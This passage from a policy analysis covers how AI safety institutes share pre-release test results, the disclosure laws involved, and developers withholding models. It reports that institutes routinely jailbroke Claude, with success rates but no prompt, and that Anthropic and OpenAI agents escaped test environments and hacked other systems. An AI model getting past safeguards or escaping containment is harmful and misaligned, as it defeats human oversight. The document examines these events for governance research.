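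The US institute asked both models multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, and they did about as well as the models used for comparison. The upgraded Claude beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use software to analyse them. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

The institutes published safeguard results only for Claude. The US institute used public jailbreaks, and the UK institute used both public and private ones. Both institutes routinely got past the model's refusals. An attack that the UK institute had developed against the previous version of Sonnet still worked on 77.8% of harmful questions from a public set at the first attempt, and on 97.8% within five attempts (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their technical report calls it "Known Attack #1" and omits the prompt. Readers could therefore see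 that the safeguards were weak without learning how to defeat them, much as Canada's guidance recommends.

The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. It also had trouble using software tools, so the testers had to adapt their set-up. Both technical reports warn against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or ready for release.

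This kind of joint test requires relatively little from a developer. Each institute had its own access to the model, so neither had to get the company's secrets from the other, and the UK institute did not have to share its private questions. The institutes must have discussed their findings to interpret them together, but they have not said whether they exchanged full transcripts. Parallel access continued in 2025, when the institutes tested Anthropic's safety filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes these tests as part of the company's "respective agreements" with the two institutes.

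Even when only two institutes run a test, other agencies may see material from it. According to the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. A developer that wants to limit sharing should therefore ask each institute which other agencies it will involve, as well as which countries.

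The reports also show why a partner may need more than a summary. The o1 report gives the model's score on the apprentice challenges as 46% in its summary of the hacking tests but as 36% in the detailed results, which matches NIST's figure. The upgraded Claude scored 36% at this level in the November report and 46% in the December one. The group had only 13 or 14 challenges, so each one changes the score by seven or eight percentage points. A partner that received only the headline figure could easily misjudge which model was better, but with the results for each challenge it could work out why the scores differed.

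### What the network promised

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes promises to share results "as appropriate", which is a looser commitment than the memorandum's. The network's *Mission statement* says only that members' work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic evaluations, so a member could keep the promise without sharing any results.

The Seoul Statement, the network's founding document, set no specific goals or mechanisms for the institutes' collaboration, as CSIS pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a think-tank paper from just before the network's first meeting in November 2024. IAPS recommended that members identify the kinds of information they should share and develop ways of sharing it.

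### Three joint exercises

In the network's first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. They wanted to find out whether they would get the same results from the same tests, though they knew some of the tests were too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

On a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore's team at first got a score of 89.9% for the model, while the American team got 96.4% and the British team 94.8%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted answers from the model's replies in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning.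 After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The teams could compare transcripts freely because the model was open. With an unreleased model, they might have needed the developer's permission to show each other the transcripts that explained the difference. If they had exchanged only scores, they might have concluded that the model behaved differently in Singapore.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. Singapore led it, and members translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) names the two models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but reports their results as "Model A" and "Model B". The labels give little anonymity because both models' weights can be downloaded and the prompts are public, but they keep the report from reading like a ranking of two companies'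 products.

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest. It tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led the work on hacking. This time the models were not all open. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the fraud and leakage tests used one open-weight and one closed-weight model as agents, and another pair to grade them. The hacking tests used two open-source models. The network did not name any of the six models.

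A closed-weight model can still be publicly available, and most people who use such models do so through an ordinary account. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), relies on developers' statements to describe which languages the closed models support, which suggests that the models were already on the market. The tasks came mostly from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. So the first two exercises clearly avoided proprietary models, and the third probably used no confidential information either.

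Even in the language where each did best, the closed model behaved safely in only about 57% of tasks and the open one in about 35%. The two grading models disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time. The members warned that the set of tasks was small, and they treated lessons about method as the main result. One lesson was that letting agents process 5 million tokens of text in the hacking tests, instead of 2.5 million, produced almost no extra successes.

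UK AISI's summary also differs from the full report. According to the summary, Model F's hacking performance fell when testers made its output more random. Seah and colleagues found that this happened to Model E, and that Model F was largely unaffected. An institute that planned its own tests from the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two. The third still used the US institute's version of a public hacking benchmark, software the institute could share without revealing anything about a company's model.

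### The network's turn to methods

The network moved further in this direction when it changed its name in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluations. The US institute, CAISI, hosted members in San Diego that month. It promised to keep advocating for "U.S. interests" and for high measurement standards in the network's discussions (CAISI, 2026). An institute with that aim can share methods more easily than an American company's test results.

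*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers how to define a test's aims and choose suitable evaluations. UK AISI explains that members have also looked at settings, scoring, logs and debugging, which caused problems for the three teams in 2024. If institutes agree on these in advance, they will have less need to inspect each other's transcripts, and a score will be more useful to a partner that cannot see anything else.

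Some members have also continued the work in pairs. After the third exercise showed that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, the Singapore and Korean institutes ran their own study of how agents leak data during routine use (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). Two members can agree on a narrow question more easily than ten can, even when no company's secrets are involved.

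### Why developers find two countries easier than ten

A developer that lets the UK and US institutes share its test results with each other can find out who will read them and negotiate terms with both. Sharing with the whole network adds eight more members, each with its own secrecy laws and computer systems, and the membership could change after the developer has agreed.

The developer also has more influence over an institute that depends on it for access than over a member that never had access and so has none to lose. That member could still lose its partners' trust, but the developer would have to rely on other governments to impose that penalty.

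Some members may also use the information for purposes other than research. The European Union's AI Office, which took part in the third exercise, enforces EU rules on the companies that make these models. A developer might reasonably worry that a finding it shared for research would be used in an investigation. This worry explains why a company might agree to share a report with one foreign institute but not with all ten members, though it does not justify keeping a serious danger from a regulator.

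### What the other members lose

Institutes without direct access get most of their information after the launch, when the developer or a better-connected institute publishes it. By then people in their countries may already be using the model. These institutes also miss whatever the published version leaves out. After the two joint tests in 2024, for example, another government could read the American biology scores but not the British findings, unless the UK institute sent them privately.

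The less connected members also lose practice. An institute that works only with open models learns how to run a test, but it cannot find out whether its questions are hard enough for the strongest unreleased models. It will also find it harder to judge another institute's claims about those models. This could leave these members dependent on the UK and US institutes even after years of joint exercises.

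Institutes with access also lose out when they don't share results, because they go without the language skills of the rest of the network. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards in other languages were generally slightly weaker than in English. In several languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions. The network has many fluent speakers, who are well placed to notice this. Neither of the UK–US tests covered multilingual performance, so weaknesses like these could remain when a model is released.

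One way around this would be for members to send their tests to an institute with access to the model, instead of that institute sending its results to every member. Kenya has already written fraud tasks for the network. The UK or US institute could run such tasks on an unreleased model, tell the developer about any failures, and give Kenya its results after launch, or earlier if the developer agreed. Kenya would have to trust the other institute to run the tasks properly and keep them out of training data. But the developer could address Kenya's concerns before launch, and the testing institute would not have to share results with other members before then.

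The UK institute may not remain one of the well-connected members. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from it before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Under the memorandum, the US institute could in principle share its own results for such a model, as the UK institute did with the US institute in June 2024. But the US institute has no published obligation to do so, and it would be unlikely to volunteer results for a model that the White House had asked companies to keep from British testers.

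## What the law makes institutes disclose or keep secret

An institute can promise a developer that it will keep test results confidential, but it must still obey disclosure laws. In Britain and the United States, anyone can ask a government body for its records, and the body has to release them unless an exemption applies. Other laws restrict sharing. For example, a US official who passes on a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, even if the secrets would be useful to an ally.

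### Freedom of information in the United States

Someone who asks a federal agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) does not have to explain why. The requester could be a journalist, a foreign researcher or a rival developer. The agency normally has 20 working days to decide what to release. Nine exemptions let it withhold information, but it must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

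Developers care most about FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency "obtained from a person", including a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in an access agreement can therefore help a record qualify for Exemption 4, although the record remains subject to FOIA.

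Exemption 4 covers information "obtained from a person", which makes a test report harder to protect than a document from the company's own files. Courts have generally refused to apply the exemption to information the government produced itself, unless releasing it would reveal what a company had supplied. An institute that wrote the questions, ran the test and calculated the score produced much of the report itself. A federal laboratory can protect some results of joint work for up to five years if it signs a cooperative research and development agreement. NIST described its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding, so it is unclear whether they carry this protection.

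FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected the exemption the Navy had relied on to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at one of its bases. An agency can still protect such information by classifying it (Exemption 1) or finding another statute that covers it (Exemption 3). The US institute's evaluations are mostly unclassified, so a transcript with correct instructions for making a weapon might have no obvious protection until somebody classified it.

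Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice, so an agency can usually withhold a draft report more easily than a final one. None of the exemptions allows an agency to withhold information from Congress.

### Freedom of information in Britain

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the UK institute because the institute is part of a government department. The department has 20 working days to reply to a request, though it can take longer to weigh the public interest. It normally has to say whether it holds the information, but it can refuse to if the answer would itself reveal something exempt, such as the existence of an unreleased model.

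Section 41 of the Act protects information that the department obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the other party could sue over. This suits a developer's design documents, but it does not cover scores or conclusions that the institute produced itself. Section 43 can cover those, because it protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm a company's commercial interests, whoever created it. But the department can use section 43 only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A company that only wants to avoid embarrassment has a weak case, particularly if customers are already using the model.

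British law addresses the dangers of disclosure more directly than American law does. It has separate exemptions for national security, the prevention of crime and threats to people's health or safety, and the department can use them without classifying a document. Another exemption protects ongoing research that the department plans to publish, if early release would harm the work. A further exemption covers confidential information from a foreign government, which should reassure the US institute if it sends results to London.

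### When sharing is a crime

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and several other kinds of business information that they learn through their work. An official who does so faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses the job. The Act covers information from an agency's own examination of a company as well as documents the company hands over, so it could apply to test results.

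The Act covers private disclosures as well as publication, so an American official could break the law by emailing a developer's secrets to the UK institute. It allows disclosures that the law authorises, but the UK–US memorandum of understanding is not a law. The official's safest course is to get the developer's written consent.

If no exemption covers a test result, FOIA requires the agency to release it on request, which makes the disclosure lawful under the Trade Secrets Act. An official could therefore have to give a journalist a result that would have been legally risky to volunteer to an ally.

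Companies can use the Trade Secrets Act to stop a release. Agencies generally have to tell a company before they disclose information it marked as confidential, and the company can then object. If the agency goes ahead, the company can sue, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). British departments usually consult the company too, but make the decision themselves.

### Europe's confidentiality duty

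Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It specifically protects trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. A regulator would therefore find it hard to keep a large collection of old transcripts in case they became useful.

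The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act still allow authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission and member states can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality arrangement between them protects it adequately. The UK and US institutes test models but do not regulate companies, so it is doubtful whether they count as regulators for this purpose. The Commission could therefore find it easier to send the international network of institutes a general warning than the evidence for it.

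### One request in two countries

Suppose a journalist hears about the unreleased model that can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory step, and she asks both institutes for their test reports two weeks before launch. She has good reason to ask the US institute because officials had told it to pause its public reports while they implemented the June executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

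Each institute has 20 working days to reply to a freedom of information request, so if someone files requests with both about two weeks before a launch, the replies are due about two weeks after it. The requester could ask the US institute to hurry, but it would have ten days to decide whether to do so. Freedom of information law will rarely get a bad result to the public in time to affect a release.

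The two institutes would then go through the report part by part. The table shows the likely arguments, though courts have had little chance to apply either law to AI test reports.

| Part of the report | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Hard to withhold after launch unless classified | Commercial harm is a strong argument before launch and a weaker one afterwards |
| Transcripts | Dangerous passages may need classification; the rest is uncertain | Safety or national security for dangerous passages; commercial harm for the rest |
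| Elicitation method | May need classification, because the institute created it | National security, crime prevention or continuing research |
| Safeguard weakness | Exemption 4 if it reveals a confidential design; otherwise may need classification | Crime prevention or commercial harm, at least until the developer fixes it |
| Model details | Exemption 4; the Trade Secrets Act also forbids release | Breach of confidence |

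Test transcripts are the hardest records to classify under American law. The institute wrote the prompts, but the replies came from a company's model, and a court would have to decide whether the institute "obtained" them from the company. If so, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act could cover them.

If both institutes refuse, the journalist can appeal within the US agency and then sue, or ask the British department for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner. Either route can take many months. It might be quicker to send a new request after launch, when the institutes can no longer argue that the score would reveal an unreleased product. She would probably get a score and a description of the test, which is close to what Canada's guidance recommends that evaluators publish anyway, but not the method or the dangerous passages.

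### The unpublished US framework

The most prominent recent dispute under these laws is over the American government's rules for testing models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a developer would let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to anyone else, and selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. The order called for a classified process to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, but it did not call for the framework itself to be classified.

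The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline, but it would not reveal the contents of its AI model evaluation framework or say who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An unnamed official told Axios that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

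Outsiders know the terms mostly through people who attended or heard about these meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects the press reports. The framework apparently covers only closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define "closed" or "advanced". During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logged every use, and even the company's employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capabilities.

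The unpublished terms probably include the ones that matter most for sharing results. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework was expected to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. An ally that wants a test result from the US institute cannot check whether these terms bar the institute from sending it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

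There are reasonable arguments for keeping parts of such a framework secret. Knowing the exact test thresholds could help a developer keep a model just below them, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone trying to steal it. These arguments do not apply to procedural terms such as the length of the review. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they supported the administration's work on safe AI but objected to a confidential process. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News covered the dispute on 10 September.

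### The lawsuit and the refusal

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had tried to get the framework through FOIA requests sent on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and requested an index of anything the agencies withheld, with their reasons (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026).

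The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September the group sued all four agencies and asked the court to order a faster response. The group argued that the records would soon lose their value, since developers were releasing new models under the secret rules every few weeks or months. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) made the group's broader case that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress, which companies could release products.

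The White House science office released the first records within two weeks. It had blacked out almost everything in the 132 pages except the names of a few officials, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and documents identifying trusted partners.

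On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement. An agreement about which records to look for does not necessarily oblige an agency to release them, so the government may not have broken it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index:

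| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's commercial argument is strongest for the 28 messages. It says it compiled the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, which is the kind of information Exemption 4 protects.

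The government's case for withholding the framework looks weaker. Exemption 1 requires properly classified information, and an official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials can sometimes classify a record after someone requests it, but they would need to explain why releasing a framework they had already discussed with several companies would harm national security. For Exemption 3, the government relies on a 2015 law that protects cyber threat information shared with it, which does not obviously cover rules the government wrote itself. Exemption 5 usually protects internal advice given before a decision, and the framework was apparently a finished document that outsiders had seen. But the government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

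Protect Democracy's FOIA case shows how little the law can guarantee when the government is determined to keep something secret. Three months after asking for a seven-page document, the group had learned only the document's title, date and length. The US institute is not one of the four defendants, and the withheld records are not test results.

### When "voluntary" testing may not be voluntary

The June order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. The same month, OpenAI restricted its launch of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request.

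The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these actions made the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer now knows what the government can do to a company that resists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of American politics, reached a similar conclusion before the framework was finished. The directive is good evidence that the government can stop a release, but weaker evidence that a company would suffer for refusing a test, since Anthropic's models had also raised security concerns.

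Informal pressure also leaves both the company and the institute without the protections of a law. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block one. A company can challenge a formal order in court more easily than a request it felt unable to refuse. The institute gets no legal right to the information and no rule about who else may see it.

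### Europe's power to compel

The European Commission has had formal powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate the provider's model through an interface or even by accessing the source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reported that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers as well as for refusing access.

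The first big test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

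Some lawyers argue that such testing is beyond the Commission's reach because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could say they had intended only a simulation, and the Commission could reply that the agents had attacked real systems. If the exemption is broad, the Commission may be able to compel access to a model only once it is on sale, weeks after institutes with voluntary access have seen it.

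### American proposals for compulsory access

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress that would give the government more power over leading models. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they would affect information differently.

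Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company would then have a reason to answer questions fully, because leaving a question unanswered could delay its launch, but it would also have a stronger motive to hide a bad result.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could notice problems that nobody outside would know to ask about. They would also learn many trade secrets, so the rules on what they could tell colleagues would matter more than they do now. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials might learn of a serious weakness without a fixed standard to judge it against.

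The administration's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has argued that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that the government also needs power to investigate serious incidents. A reporting duty would not by itself give an institute access to an unreleased model. It would also depend on companies noticing their own incidents, and Anthropic initially missed one of its four incidents.

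### What compulsion changes

Compulsory access largely removes a developer's ability to threaten to withhold its next model. An institute could warn an ally or publish a critical report without worrying about losing access to future models. The company could still refuse to sell its model in that market, but leaving one as large as the EU or the United States would cost far more than ignoring a testing request.

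A company that has to cooperate may still hand over only what officials ask for. American courts have taken this worry seriously for decades. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), campaigners wanted safety reports that a nuclear industry body had given the regulator voluntarily and in confidence. The appeals court let the regulator withhold them and did not require it to use its legal powers to get the reports instead. The court judged, without measuring the effect, that people will probably stop cooperating if the government betrays their confidences.

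Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer cooperating voluntarily would share ten useful documents, while a developer under compulsion would hand over the seven that officials know to request. If a developer refuses to take part in the voluntary system, the institute gets nothing. The voluntary system then provides more information on average only if the chance of cooperation is above 70%. If officials knew to request only four documents, that threshold would fall to 40%.

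Penalties for misleading answers help only partly, because an honest answer to a narrow question can leave out the most important fact. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report any evidence of certain dangers, even if no one asks. It could also guarantee a minimum level of access while allowing further voluntary cooperation, such as help from the company's engineers.

Requiring companies to hand over information would not necessarily make it easier to share. Article 78 restricts what the Commission can do with a company's secrets even though the company had to provide them, while a developer that cooperates voluntarily can agree to let an ally see everything. American lawmakers could avoid this problem by naming the permitted recipients in the law. An official could then legally send a result to a named foreign institute without asking the developer first.

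## Whether companies withdraw access, and why

The main practical argument against sharing results is that a developer that feels exposed will withhold its next model. Developers kept unreleased models from the UK institute in 2024 and again in 2026, but neither the press reports nor the companies' statements about those episodes describe a developer cutting off access because an institute had leaked a result or published something unwelcome. The companies' complaints in 2024 were mostly practical, and in 2026 the White House had asked them to hold the models back.

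### The complaints of 2024

In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading AI companies and governments would work together to test new models before release. The announcement did not specify whether every company would give the UK institute access to every model, or how early they would do so.

*AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) summarised a Financial Times report from that February. Companies wanted the institute to work faster, and to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. According to dig.watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". The question about faults has some bearing on sharing, because a fault matters more to a company if ministers or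 the public will hear about it.

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give the UK institute their models before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without leaving time for the institute to test it. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. But Meta still had no agreement with the US institute in June 2026, so it probably had other reasons besides wanting to deal with only one government.

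Politico's account may have been incomplete. Someone who claimed to have heard privately from the institute and one of the developers wrote online that the article was wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. Outsiders could not check this, since neither the institute nor the developers like to discuss unreleased products.

Whatever access UK AISI had in April, it improved within months. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and the institute reported several pre-deployment tests in its first year or so. Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that it had tested 16 models by November, including one from OpenAI, though that total may include models tested only after release. Officials said companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading". That is a flattering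 explanation, but the companies had no legal duty to cooperate.

Resentment over publication probably did not cause the early trouble with access. The institute published its results for four leading models in May 2024, after the complaints, and did not name the models.

### The interruption of 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September 2026. Only approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, could use it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the UK institute while giving access to similar American organisations. Kelly wrote that the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, but it had also missed Claude 3. The news raised fears of a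 "protectionist" trend among American developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported worries in Britain that Washington would become the only government to review the most advanced models.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. Kelly treated the models launched on 22 September as withheld too, though the evidence is firmer for Mythos 5.1.

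The administration wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. This is a reasonable concern if a new model is good at hacking, because officials may want to repair weak systems before anyone abroad can use it. It is less clear why a close ally's government testers were risky enough to justify the delay when private American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1.

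An unnamed senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But the UK institute had tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before they launched earlier that year. Either the policy was newer than the official implied or nobody had enforced it consistently.

The White House had already begun to take more control over access. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reproduces the report. Anthropic had previously chosen the users of its models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had done the same through a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift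 of power from the companies to the government. A White House official, however, told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases.

Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House. A Reuters account in the Straits Times called the change a softer stance on international safety work but gave no reason for it.

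Cavanaugh and Camilleri's often-quoted figure of 17 days before access returned is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Mythos 5.1 was released without British testing 40 days before the Telegraph's story, and any testing would have had to start even earlier. The White House has not published the dates of its request or its reversal. The reversal also only allowed the companies to hand over the models, and they still had to do so.

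### Whether oversharing played a part

The UK institute published its report on the Mythos 5 hacking incident on 4 August, four weeks before Anthropic launched the next Mythos model without involving the institute. The timing raises the possibility of retaliation. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. A company annoyed with an institute could easily cite a government request to hide that motive.

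But the White House explanation fits the facts better. The request covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible, which suggests that officials were involved from the start. And if Anthropic had been punishing the institute, a change of policy in Washington would not have solved the problem.

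Institutes have also passed on or published results about closed models without any reported withdrawal in protest. The UK institute sent its Claude 3.5 Sonnet results to the US institute in 2024, and the two institutes then published joint reports on an upgraded Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. In 2026 the UK institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview and its report on the Mythos 5 incident. That makes five cases, which is too few to rule out fairly frequent retaliation. Suppose developers cut access after 45% of such disclosures. The chance of seeing none in five independent cases would still be about 5%:

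0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05

These five cases were not a random sample either. The developers probably knew about most of the disclosures beforehand, and institutes presumably share what they expect developers to tolerate. The cases are therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if an institute shared a damaging result over a developer's objection. A developer could also withdraw access quietly, by offering a shorter testing period or leaving the institute out of the next launch, and neither side would have much reason to explain why publicly.

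The events of 2026 still weaken the case for extreme caution. An institute that kept every secret would have lost access to Mythos 5.1 anyway. If an institute may lose access to the next model for reasons beyond its control, the access it would lose through a leak is worth somewhat less than the 50 units in the earlier calculation.

### The US institute's reporting line

The US institute kept its access that autumn, but officials and critics disagreed about who should supervise its work. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage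 the institute about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

Cairncross's office also made the request to keep models from British testers. If the plan went ahead, it would help supervise senior staff at the UK institute's closest partner. Those staff would probably be reluctant to share results with the UK institute about a model that their supervisor wanted to keep in the United States.

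Two former government officials told the Associated Press about the request for institute staff to report informally to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the disagreement over this arrangement. Some critics worried that the executive branch would politicise the institute's decisions, or that someone would alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director.

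Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they broadly agree about the direction of the change. Neither shows that anyone altered a finding. The institute had stopped publishing its reports by August, when Congress began to ask why. The plan to move staff in October cannot explain why publication stopped, although Kratsios and Cairncross may already have been involved in running the institute by then.

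Neither account mentions a developer that withdrew access because of the new arrangement. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, but it did so by August, before the press reported the change. Continued cooperation in the United States is also hard to interpret, because a developer might trust the institute or might be afraid to refuse an agency close to a White House that can disrupt its launches.

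### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer worried about protecting its information can act against its own staff instead of withdrawing the evaluator's access. Three former OpenAI researchers say something like this happened to them in autumn 2026. Their case involved the nonprofit evaluator METR, but government testers also rely on conversations with company staff.

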